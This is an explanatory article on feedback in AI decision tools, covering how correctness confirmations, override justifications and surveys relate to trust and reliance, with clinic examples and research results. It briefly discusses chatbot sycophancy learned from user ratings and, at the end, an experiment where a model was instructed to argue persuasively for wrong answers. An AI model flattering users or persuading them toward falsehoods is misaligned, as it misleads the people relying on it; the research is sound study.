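# User feedback in AI tools and its effect on trust: correctness confirmations, override justifications and post-decision surveys

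## What counts as feedback and how reliance is measured

User feedback in AI tools is information that people give about an AI system's output or their experience of using it. Chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. Hospital software asks doctors who dismiss a warning to pick a reason from a list. Other tools give users a short questionnaire after a decision. Developers use the feedback to find faults, and sometimes as training data. Many designers also hope that regularly judging an AI's answers will help users notice when they rely on it too much. Feedback can be useful to developers whether or not it has this effect. Testing for the effect requires knowing what each type of feedback records and what counts as too much reliance.

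### Three devices in one clinic

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a high fever and runs the case through an AI diagnostic tool, which outputs "probably dengue fever". The doctor has to start treatment now, but the blood test results will take two days.

A correctness confirmation is a button beside the output for marking it right or wrong. Suppose a tool diagnoses dengue and the doctor immediately presses "wrong". The mark records the doctor's belief, but the tool still has no information about what the patient has. If a blood test later confirms dengue, a developer who counted the mark as the tool's error would be counting the doctor's error instead. A mark made two days later, with the laboratory result on the screen, is a much better record of whether the tool was right. Anyone who interprets these marks therefore needs to know when users made them and what they knew at the time.

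Doctors give override justifications only when they reject a tool's advice, at the moment they reject it. HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes a specification called CDS Hooks that connects hospital record systems to outside advice services. Advice appears on the doctor's screen as a "card". The doctor can accept a suggestion on it, ignore it, or dismiss it with or without a reason. After a dismissal, the hospital system can send back the card's identifier, the time, the outcome "overridden" and, optionally, a reason from a list and a free-text comment. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, the formal definition of this message, allows only two outcomes, accepted and overridden. The advice service supplies the list of reasons, so its developer decides which objections a doctor can make with one click. An ignored card produces no message, partly because the doctor may still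 act on it later. The message has no field for whether the advice was right. A doctor who accepts bad advice isn't asked for a reason, so override justifications don't cover cases in which someone relied on the tool and should not have.

In a post-decision survey, doctors report how confident they are, how much they trust the tool and how useful they found it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Eight measured participants' self-reported confidence in their decisions, five used a standard scale for trust in automation and four measured perceived trust in some other way. All of these measures record attitudes, which can differ from behaviour.

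Tools also collect implicit feedback, meaning signals from behaviour such as accepting, editing or undoing an output, without putting any question to the user.

### Where the information goes

Correctness marks, override reasons and survey answers go from the user to the developer. Under HL7's specification, an advice service has no further contact with the hospital system after sending a card. Reports of acceptance and rejection exist so that the service can improve, and the doctor gets nothing back through that channel.

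Outcome feedback is what the user learns about how a case turned out, in this example from the blood test. Whether a doctor receives it does not depend on whether the doctor answers any questions from the tool.

Giving feedback can also affect the user who gives it. Having to press "right" or "wrong", or to type a reason, may make the doctor stop and look again. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, recommend similar friction, such as an extra click at a critical point, to slow users down and reduce their reliance. But reducing reliance is an improvement only when the output is wrong, and a pause could just as well lead a doctor to reject good advice.

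One feedback feature can serve more than one of these paths. If the software shows the blood test next to the doctor's earlier mark, the doctor can treat the mark as a prediction and check it. Without that step, the developer gets information from the mark, but the doctor learns nothing about the patient.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the AI will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by asking users. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output. A doctor with little trust in the tool may follow it because the waiting room is full, while one who trusts it a great deal may still overrule it for an unusual patient. Ibrahim and colleagues write that trust guides the intention to rely, but that the wish to save time or avoid risk also influences whether people do so.

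Some survey measures of trust have names that suggest they measure reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks, reports "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system for later decisions. This measure belongs with trust because it is an answer to a survey question.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting right output. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, attributes overreliance to users rating the system's skill too high or their own too low, and underreliance to the opposite errors. Trust calibration is a related aim that concerns users' attitudes, and it means matching their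 trust to how well the AI performs.

### Why agreement is a poor guide

The easiest measure for a developer to collect is how often users follow the tool's advice. Suppose two doctors each work through the same 100 cases with a tool that is right in 80 of them.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 15 | 6 |
| Agreement with the tool | 91 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
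| Overreliance (share of wrong outputs accepted) | 75% | 30% |
| Underreliance (share of right outputs rejected) | 5% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 81 | 86 |

User A agrees with the tool more often and would seem more satisfied, but also accepts three-quarters of its mistakes. User B rejects a few more good outputs but catches 14 of the 20 bad ones, and gets five more cases right overall. The last row is accurate only if rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right answer. This is true for yes-or-no questions, but a doctor choosing among a dozen possible diseases may reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another.

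Doctors with the same agreement rate can get very different results. If a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, a doctor who accepts 80 of its outputs could have accepted the 80 right ones and scored 100, or accepted all 20 wrong ones along with 60 right ones and scored 60. The rate also doesn't measure trust, because it counts actions. It doesn't establish reliance either, because the doctor may have reached the same diagnosis alone. Raees and Papangelis found agreement rates in eight of their 22 studies and point out that the rate doesn't show whether agreeing with the AI was right.

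Final accuracy, which 16 of those studies report, is a better measure but can still mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some saw a single verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with a written explanation. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% with the simplest display to 77.4% with the fullest, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Accuracy improved because people agreed with the AI more often, which helps when the advice is usually right, and there was no sign that they had become better at spotting errors. The fall in rejections is less certain than the rise in acceptance. A test across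 all four displays found no reliable difference on wrong advice, though adding the separate verdicts did lower rejections significantly, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

In the same experiment, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so a developer who treated every override as a report of an AI mistake would have been wrong about twice as often as right. All four groups also scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting all the advice.

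### Would the user have said the same anyway?

If the doctor already suspected dengue and the tool's output is dengue, the final diagnosis shows nothing about the tool's influence. Researchers deal with this by asking for a first answer, then showing the advice, then asking for a final answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis use some version of this procedure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), whose running example is an AI screening tool for dengue, separates the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

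| First diagnosis | AI advice | Final diagnosis | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right one | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the wrong one | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the right one | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong one | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

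*Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise counts over- and underreliance only where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. This is narrower than counting every accepted wrong output, and it can change the figures considerably. User A in the earlier example accepted 15 wrong outputs and rejected five. If A had already made the same mistake unaided in nine of the 15, and at first disagreed with the tool in the other six and in the five rejected cases, then A switched to a wrong answer in six of 11 cases. That is 55%, compared with 75% on the broad count. The narrow count is closer to measuring how the tool affected the doctor's judgement, but the broad count is closer to what matters for patients, who get the wrong treatment either way. In everyday use, the narrow count often can't be calculated, because records such as the HL7 message have no place for a first diagnosis.

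Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also start from cases of disagreement. They separate the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. For example, suppose the tool is right in 12 of 20 disagreements and the doctor in eight, and each case contains enough information to tell which is right. The best possible score is 20 correct decisions. The doctor follows the tool 15 times, three too many, so the best score possible at that rate is 17. But the doctor follows ten of the 12 right outputs and five of the eight wrong ones, and so scores 13. Of the seven correct decisions lost, three are due to following the tool too often and four to following it in the wrong cases.

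Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining doctor and tool could add. Always following the tool would score 12, so combining the two could add at most eight, and the losses are 3/8 and 4/8. Separating the losses matters because they have different remedies. A doctor who misjudges the tool's overall accuracy may only need to be told the true figure, but choosing the right cases requires information that varies from patient to patient.

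### Weight of advice

Many judgements are matters of degree, and there a user can go part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of dengue at 40%, the tool's figure is 80%, and the doctor ends at 70%. The weight is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, so the doctor moved three-quarters of the way to the tool's figure. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the user's estimate, and 1 means the user adopted the tool's figure.

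*GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits the index to Harvey and Fischer (1997) and applies it to people who worked out a monthly payment towards a goal and then saw GPT's average answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) shows the index's main advantage over agreement. When a user's final prediction is close to the model's, the weight is high if the user changed their mind a lot and low if they were close to begin with.

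The ratio falls below 0 when the user moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when the user overshoots it, and researchers often set such values to the nearest limit. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the denominator is so small that a minor revision can produce a large weight. A doctor who starts at 79%, sees advice of 80% and ends at 82% gets a weight of 3. How researchers handle these cases can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, reports a pooled estimate of 0.55 for the weight on a personal AI's advice. A case-by-case version gave 0.41 after leaving out cases where the advice was less than five units from the first estimate and limiting the ratios to between 0 and 1.

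A weight of 0.75 can also be good or bad. In the example, the tool moved the doctor closer to the truth if the patient has dengue, and further from it if not. Like the agreement rate, the index can show overreliance only if the correct answer is known.

All of these measures suit tools that give one answer at one moment. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they start to fail with chatbots. A conversation may have no clear point at which the user takes or refuses advice, and a user may adopt an answer's general direction while doubting one of its facts. Passi and colleagues add that most research assumes a known right answer and an output that is wholly right or wholly wrong. A thumbs-down on a page of text has a similar problem, since it applies to the whole page even if only one sentence is wrong.

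### Judging the result or judging the decision to defer

So far, reliance has counted as appropriate or not depending on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is the wrong test. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which the AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand.

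Fok and Weld's alternative, strategy-graded reliance, judges reliance by whether the AI could be expected, at the time of the decision, to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person should defer, and deferring is still reasonable even if the AI then makes a rare mistake. The expectation can rest on past performance alone or also on features of the case. They give the example of photographers who leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. The expectation can also depend on what the AI recommends. Someone who knows that a cautious system's positive findings are nearly always correct may check only the negative ones.

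The same doctor can do badly by one standard and well by the other. A third user of the 80-in-100 tool, for example, would be right in 70 cases alone, cannot tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones, and accepts them all. This user overrelies on 100% of the wrong outputs by the outcome standard, but the strategy is sound because it yields 80 correct decisions instead of 70. However, accepting everything can never do better than the tool, and B's 86 correct decisions show how much a doctor who can tell the cases apart would gain. Fok and Weld acknowledge that grading by strategy also has a weakness, since people who misjudge their accuracy relative to the AI can choose a policy that seems reasonable to them but lowers the team's performance.

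What a doctor should learn from a single result depends on the standard chosen. One wrong output from the clinic's tool is no reason to stop using it, since a tool that is right in 80% of cases will be wrong in one of every five on average. But a doctor who hears only "the AI was wrong about that patient" may decide to stop. A run of results for both the tool and the doctor's own first diagnoses, preferably sorted by type of patient, would improve the doctor's strategy. Correctness confirmations could supply some of these results if doctors made them after the blood test and the software showed them the tally. Confirmations made on the spot would mostly show doctors their own opinions.

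## Four views of what feedback is for

People who study, build and regulate AI tools disagree about whom feedback should help. Some researchers want tools to show users how past cases turned out, so that users learn when to rely on the AI. Others care more about making users stop and think before they decide. US health officials have argued that feedback should inform the hospitals and companies that can repair a faulty tool. Critics, including some software companies, point to the burden of so many requests for feedback. One person can hold several of these views, but the views lead to different designs.

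### Show users how cases turned out

A doctor who never learns what a patient had can check an AI's diagnosis only against their own. The tool then looks wrong whenever the two diagnoses differ, even if the doctor's is the mistaken one, and looks right whenever both are wrong in the same way. Using the tool for longer doesn't help, because the doctor checks every new case in the same faulty way.

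Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that research has underestimated what people can achieve with AI because most experiments give them little chance to learn. They draw on studies showing that people who experience a task's probabilities through repeated trials make decisions close to what probability theory suggests, while people who only read a description of the task do not. By the same reasoning, a doctor may learn more about a tool from watching it succeed and fail than from reading that it is 80% accurate.

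Outcomes also show users how good their own judgement is, which they need to know as well as how good the tool is. Suppose a tool is right for 90 of 100 adults and 60 of 100 children, while a doctor working alone is right for 75 of 100 in each group. Overall, each is right for 150 of the 200 patients. A doctor who followed the tool for adults and their own judgement for children would be right for 90 + 75 = 165. Unless someone tells the doctor about this difference, they can discover it only by seeing the tool's results and their own, sorted by age.

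Berger and colleagues argue that explanations are part of this learning. An explanation or a confidence figure is another clue about whether to follow the advice, and users need to see outcomes to learn how reliable that clue is. If a tool bases a dengue diagnosis on a low platelet count, test results can show the doctor whether diagnoses made on that basis are usually correct. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of 74 earlier studies tentatively supports this idea.

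They accept that learning is harder when results come late or are unreliable, or when nothing visible in a case predicts whether the AI will be right. Having few cases also makes learning harder. Over 20 adult patients, the tool in the example would on average make 18 correct diagnoses and the doctor 15, a difference that chance could easily hide.

Most of their advice is for researchers, whom they urge to vary whether participants receive feedback and to report how performance changes over a session. In a working clinic, the equivalent would be to show the test result, as soon as it arrives, next to the tool's diagnosis and the doctor's first diagnosis. The software would have to do this for accepted advice as well as rejected advice, because a doctor who saw results only for overrides would never find out about the wrong diagnoses they had accepted.

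### Make users think and answer for the choice

Learning from outcomes takes many cases, but the current patient needs a good decision now. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Evaluating every AI recommendation takes effort, so people instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence and use that to decide whether to follow it. Explanations may not change this, because people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content.

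If that is right, a record of outcomes might only give users a more accurate general opinion of the tool. A doctor who has learned to follow the tool for adults could still accept a wrong diagnosis for an adult whose symptoms plainly don't fit it.

Buçinca and colleagues' remedy is the cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgement. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", and a colleague can have the same effect by asking them to rule out an alternative explicitly. For AI advice, Buçinca and colleagues tried three designs:

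- Users answer first, then see the AI's suggestion and may change their answer. People who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it. Those who have already committed themselves may also want to know why the AI disagrees.
- Users see the suggestion only if they click for it. Unrequested advice that contradicts someone's first idea can provoke resistance, and a person who has asked for advice may take more interest in it.
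- Users wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gives them time to think about the problem themselves.

None of these designs requires users to give a reason. The argument for requiring one, which comes from research on accountability, is that people who expect to explain a choice to someone else have a motive to look for its weak points beforehand. A doctor who has to type why the patient doesn't have dengue must find some evidence, and a senior colleague can then challenge it. This works only if the doctor expects someone to read the reason and is asked for it while they can still change the decision. If asked later, the doctor may simply defend the decision already made.

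Override justifications only partly fit this argument. A tool that asks for a reason when the doctor rejects its advice, but not when the doctor accepts it, makes agreement the quicker choice. That could discourage careless overrides, but it could also encourage a tired doctor to accept a bad recommendation. If the purpose of asking for reasons is to make people think, the tool should also ask for them when users accept advice, at least where a mistake would be serious.

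Forcing people to think also made them like the designs less, as Buçinca and colleagues expected. Participants in their experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose between designs by user satisfaction could therefore drop the one that worked best.

### Inform the people who can fix the tool

A doctor who notices that an alert is wrong can ignore it. The hospital's software team can correct it for every doctor and patient, but only if they know about the problem. Suppose an alert warns against a drug combination that is safe at low doses, and each of 300 doctors dismisses it twice a month. The hospital then has 600 dismissals a month. If the doctors give "low dose" as the reason for most of them, the team knows which rule to examine.

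The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the US certification programme for health record software. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2023), it wrote that simple "feedback loops" on decision support can affect its safety, appropriateness and effectiveness. With this feedback, hospitals could see how often and in what circumstances users override advice, and could include what happened afterwards in their measures of quality. ONC had proposed something similar in 2015 but dropped it after some commenters said existing systems already recorded such decisions. By 2023 it had concluded that the practice was "far from commonplace".

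ONC wanted software to export at least the advice, the action taken, any comment from the user, the user's identity, the date and the location. The export had to be in a computer-readable format so that analysts could link it to the patient's diagnosis and later health. That link matters because people often override correct advice, as they did in the used-car experiment. Linked records could also show whether a tool serves some groups of patients worse than others.

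This argument doesn't depend on changing how doctors think or on every doctor taking part. The research that ONC cited for it is about preventing and reducing faulty alerts, not making doctors better judges of advice. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a guide for clinicians, explains that certified software must offer the feedback function but users don't have to use it. The final requirement covers alerts that follow written clinical rules, not predictions from machine learning.

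The reasoning also applies to machine learning, perhaps with more force, because nobody can find the fault in a predictive model by reading its rules. In October 2026 ONC removed a requirement that developers of certified software manage the risks of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a personal website about health care and AI, argues that hospitals will now have to do the monitoring themselves. It advises them to record which alerts their staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes.

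The essay's example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The figures don't establish who was right in each case, but without a record of the reviews nobody would know there was anything to investigate.

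The priorities for designers are to save the context of each decision automatically, keep any question short and make it easy for users to name the specific fault, such as a wrong date in a chatbot's answer. Someone with the authority to change the tool also has to read the reports.

### Ask less, because asking has costs

Every question takes time. If a hospital system adds a five-second question to each of the 100 alerts a doctor sees in a day, each doctor loses more than eight minutes a day, and 200 doctors lose almost 28 hours. Busy people will probably click whatever closes the box, and if they do, the hospital loses the time and gets poor information.

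Building the feature also costs money. In *Concerns and Uncertainty In the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule*, written for a trade association of health record companies, Jamison (2024) listed ONC's feedback function among several requirements that would be hard to meet within 12 months. The association asked for another six to 12 months before enforcement. It objected to the workload and the deadline, but in the same article Jamison supports "a robust feedback mechanism" for monitoring AI tools when developers and clinicians test them in real clinics.

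ASTP/ONC, as the office was known for a time, later proposed to abolish a different part of its rules, which required developers to give clinicians access to descriptions of how decision tools were built and tested. The office wrote that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at one. The proposal kept the feedback function, but clinicians can leave a feedback button unused too.

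Asking for feedback may also distort users' opinion of the tool. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who corrected an image-recognition system's errors trusted it less, whether or not the system improved. They suggest that people remember errors better than correct outputs because errors take work to correct, and that the extra effort may also annoy them. Lower trust is good when someone trusts a tool too much, but Honeycutt and colleagues warn that it can go too far. They cite train operators who switched off automatic alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased.

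Asking people for feedback also leads them to expect that someone will act on it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite older research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their views, and less when the leader asked for their views but ignored them. A company that collects ratings but never visibly acts on them might therefore be better off not asking for them.

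Users' ratings may not measure whether an answer is correct, since a user who could reliably tell would often not have needed to ask the AI. Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, worry about training models on such ratings. If a user holds a false belief and prefers answers that agree with it, training on that user's ratings teaches the model to agree.

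Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that developers rely more on implicit feedback, such as which search results people click. They acknowledge that recommendations based on past behaviour can become narrower over time, and they describe a research-paper recommender whose results improved considerably when users also stated their interests directly. Clicks and edits also don't show whether an answer is correct, since a user who leaves a wrong answer unedited may not have noticed the mistake.

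### How far the views fit together

One design can give each group much of what it wants. Suppose that, for a small number of difficult cases, the clinic's software asks the doctor for a diagnosis before it shows the AI's. This is the only question the doctor has to answer, and making a diagnosis was already part of the job. The question makes the doctor think, and the software can record a first answer without asking for a rating afterwards. When the blood test comes back, the software adds the result and shows it to the doctor alongside both diagnoses. The hospital then analyses the combined records to find the types of patient for whom the tool does badly.

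Some of these views still conflict. People who want to reduce the burden on users see delays and extra questions as a nuisance, but Buçinca and colleagues think the method works because of that effort. A repair team wants candid reasons for overrides, including "I was in a hurry" and "I didn't understand the alert", but a doctor who knows that a supervisor will read the reason may choose one that sounds respectable. The same text box therefore can't easily serve both repair and supervision, especially if the record includes the doctor's name.

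### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle at least some of it.

1. Do people learn from outcomes? Users might work out when the AI is reliable, or they might overreact to one memorable failure. The test is whether people who have seen outcomes become better at telling right advice from wrong, and not simply more or less willing to follow it.
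2. Does answering a question improve judgement? Marking an output, correcting it, giving a first answer and typing a reason demand different amounts of thought, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others. An improvement also has to mean more than a general rise in rejections.
3. Do self-reports track behaviour? If users who report high trust also accept more wrong outputs, a short survey could serve as a cheap warning of overreliance. If they don't, the survey measures only how people feel about the tool.
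4. Do ratings reward the wrong thing? This depends on how often users prefer an answer that is pleasant, confident or familiar to one that is correct, and on what developers do with the ratings. A rating that helps an engineer find a broken feature may still be a poor target for training.
5. What should designers do when the truth is unavailable? Some outcomes take years to appear. Others never do, as when a doctor treats a patient on the AI's advice and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. Users can still stop and think in such cases, but they can't learn from a result that doesn't exist. Designers then have to decide whether a substitute, such as a second expert's opinion, is accurate enough to show to users as if it were the answer.

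## Does learning the outcome make users more discerning?

Seeing how past cases turned out can help a user learn how often the AI is right, how reliable their own judgement is, and which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. The AI's overall accuracy is the easiest of these to learn, because the user only has to keep count. But that figure is the same for every case, so it can only lead the user to follow the AI more often or less often.

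Learning about their own judgement helps doctors with individual patients if it shows them when their confidence is justified. Suppose a doctor feels sure about 50 of 100 patients and is right about 45 of them, and feels unsure about the other 50 and is right about 30. Alone, the doctor gets 75 right. A tool that is right for 40 patients in each group gets 80. A doctor who keeps their own diagnosis when sure, and takes the tool's when unsure, gets 45 + 40 = 85. Without seeing outcomes, the doctor can't know that this policy is better than following the tool for everyone. If only 35 of the 50 confident diagnoses were right, the policy would get 75, which is worse than the tool's 80.

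Learning where the AI errs also helps case by case, as with the tool that did well with adults and badly with children.

To find out whether users have become more discerning, researchers have to count right and wrong advice separately. In this invented example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
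| Before feedback | 70% | 50% | 66 |
| After feedback, if the user only relies more | 85% | 65% | 75 |
| After feedback, if the user is more discerning | 80% | 30% | 78 |

In the second row, the user's score rises by nine even though acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice have gone up by the same amount. Accuracy rose similarly in the used-car experiment because people agreed with the AI more often.

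### Comparing studies with and without feedback

The most favourable evidence comes from Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of 74 studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had collected these studies and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers shown. Only ten studies had any condition with outcome feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

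Berger and colleagues report each comparison as Hedges' g. They subtract the average score of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, from the average score of the two together, then divide the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If the better partner gets 75% right and scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.3 means the pair gets 78%, and a g of −0.3 means 72%.

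| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model. All three intervals for feedback include zero, so the data don't establish that people with feedback outperformed the better partner alone. The evidence for a difference between the two columns is stronger, at least where the AI gave explanations. Berger and colleagues put the difference in that case at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the evidence was about 21 to 1 in favour of models in which feedback mattered. Across all studies the ratio was only 2.4 to 1, and where the AI gave no explanations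 the evidence was slightly in favour of no difference.

A value of g reliably above zero would be good evidence of discernment. Nobody can beat the better partner by following the same partner every time, so a pair that beats it must be choosing between the two fairly well. A rise from a negative value towards zero is weaker evidence, because users could achieve it just by following the AI more often when the AI is the better partner. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies and found some evidence that participants learned to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

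None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the ten studies could explain their better results. Their tasks included sorting beer reviews, answering law school admission questions and finding banned items in X-rays of luggage. Researchers may be more likely to give feedback on tasks where people can learn quickly. Berger and colleagues checked each of the study characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the direction of the result stayed the same, but they couldn't rule out differences that no one had recorded. The result for feedback with explanations comes from just 24 comparisons.

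*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) examines one of the ten more closely, three experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the AI was right on 84%, 84% and 65% of the items. When the AI was right, people with its advice scored 6.3, 11.3 and 24.7 percentage points higher than people working alone. On all 23 items it got wrong, they scored lower. The pairs still beat the better partner overall, so participants must have resisted some of the bad advice. But they achieved only 38%, 36% and 21% of the improvement possible for someone who always chose correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. Feedback therefore did not stop wrong advice from doing harm, but without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much worse the harm would have been without feedback.

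### Two experiments that randomised feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, assigned outcome feedback at random. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples on their own, the first two for practice. They then saw the same couples again with an AI's forecast and could revise their estimates. The AI was right about 79% of the time and was more accurate than the participants on average.

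After each revised estimate, some participants learned whether the couple had gone on a second date. Separately, some saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's forecasts, either in general or for that couple.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Accuracy improved less, with errors falling by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second. The second drop could easily be due to chance. The charts had no reliable effect on either measure.

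Combining feedback with the charts brought no extra benefit in either experiment. This counts against the pattern in the 74 studies, where feedback appeared to help mainly when the AI gave explanations. The experiments covered only one task, and ten or 12 couples may be too few for users to learn which explanations to believe, but this is the only randomised test of the combination among the studies discussed here.

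Ahn and colleagues examined why more reliance on the AI improved accuracy so little. They counted how often participants overshot the AI's forecast (a weight above 1) or moved away from it (a weight below 0). Overshooting rose from 8.48% of cases without feedback to 21.34% with it, and moving away rose from 3.17% to 6.57%. Participants with feedback made more very accurate estimates but also more very bad ones, which partly offset the gain.

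Accuracy kept improving as participants overshot the AI's forecast, and got worse only once they had moved more than about twice the distance to it. Ahn and colleagues' error measure may partly explain this. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance and 70% of such couples do meet again. A person who answers 70% is off by 0.3 in seven cases out of ten and by 0.7 in the other three, an average error of 0.42. A person who answers 100% is exactly right in seven cases and off by 1 in three, an average error of 0.30. The measure therefore rewards exaggeration, although the bonus payments, which used squared errors, did not. Seeing only "yes" and "no" as outcomes may also have taught participants to give more extreme answers. Contradicting the AI, by contrast, made estimates worse on average.

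### One bad experience

Ahn and colleagues also examined how one couple's result affected the next decision. They had not planned this analysis, so it is more tentative than their main results. Participants with feedback who gave the AI more weight on one couple generally gave it more weight on the next. But when they had moved towards the AI's forecast and then learned that their own first estimate had been closer, they gave the AI less weight and made larger errors on the next couple. Participants without feedback, who couldn't know that the advice had made their estimates worse, showed no reliable drop in weight.

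As in the clinic example, one error is little reason to rely on a tool less. If a tool has been right in 8 of 10 diagnoses and then makes an error, its observed accuracy falls only from 80% to 73%. Beyond that small drop, the error should affect the next decision only if the two patients share something that might have misled the tool. A doctor who becomes warier of every diagnosis relies on the tool less without having learned when to rely on it.

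People can judge a track record more evenly when they haven't acted on the advice. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same 24 short records, each with eight successes and failures, and asked whether they would count on the next result being a success. Some participants learned that the records came from an AI predicting share prices, others that they came from human forecasters or dice rolls.

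Participants counted on the AI's next prediction about 80% of the time when most of its earlier ones had succeeded, and a little over 20% of the time when most had failed. In the main statistical model, they reacted slightly more strongly to a human forecaster's track record than to the AI's, though a simpler test found no reliable difference. They reacted much less strongly to past results from dice. The order of the AI's successes mattered far less than their number. If anything, participants were slightly less optimistic when the successes came late in the record.

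These are large changes of opinion for so little evidence. The favourable records contained five or six successes out of eight, and a forecaster guessing at random gets at least five right 36% of the time. Participants also saw no details of the individual predictions, so they could judge only the source's general success rate.

Herold and colleagues arranged for some groups to do well and others badly, then told participants how many of their own answers had been correct. Participants next chose whether to see one more record from an AI or a human. The effect of their results on whether they stayed with their earlier source did not differ reliably between those who had started with the AI and those who had started with a human. The feedback was about participants' own success at judging records and did not directly compare the two sources.

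### When a chatbot argues its case

A forecast or a label gives the user little to examine, but a chatbot also gives reasons, which could help users notice a mistake or lead them to abandon a correct answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on this and assigned feedback at random in the third.

The 420 students in that experiment answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and then received advice on five. Some discussed each of the five for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model no longer in service. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, the model always argued for a wrong answer, on a question the student had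 already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. Students who received feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation.

| Model's first four answers | Persuaded of the wrong answer, with feedback | Persuaded of the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference to how often students gave up a correct answer in favor of the model's. With feedback, they were three times as likely to do so when the model had been right before as when it had been wrong. Learning the outcomes seems to have protected students from the unreliable model but made them more vulnerable to errors by the reliable one.

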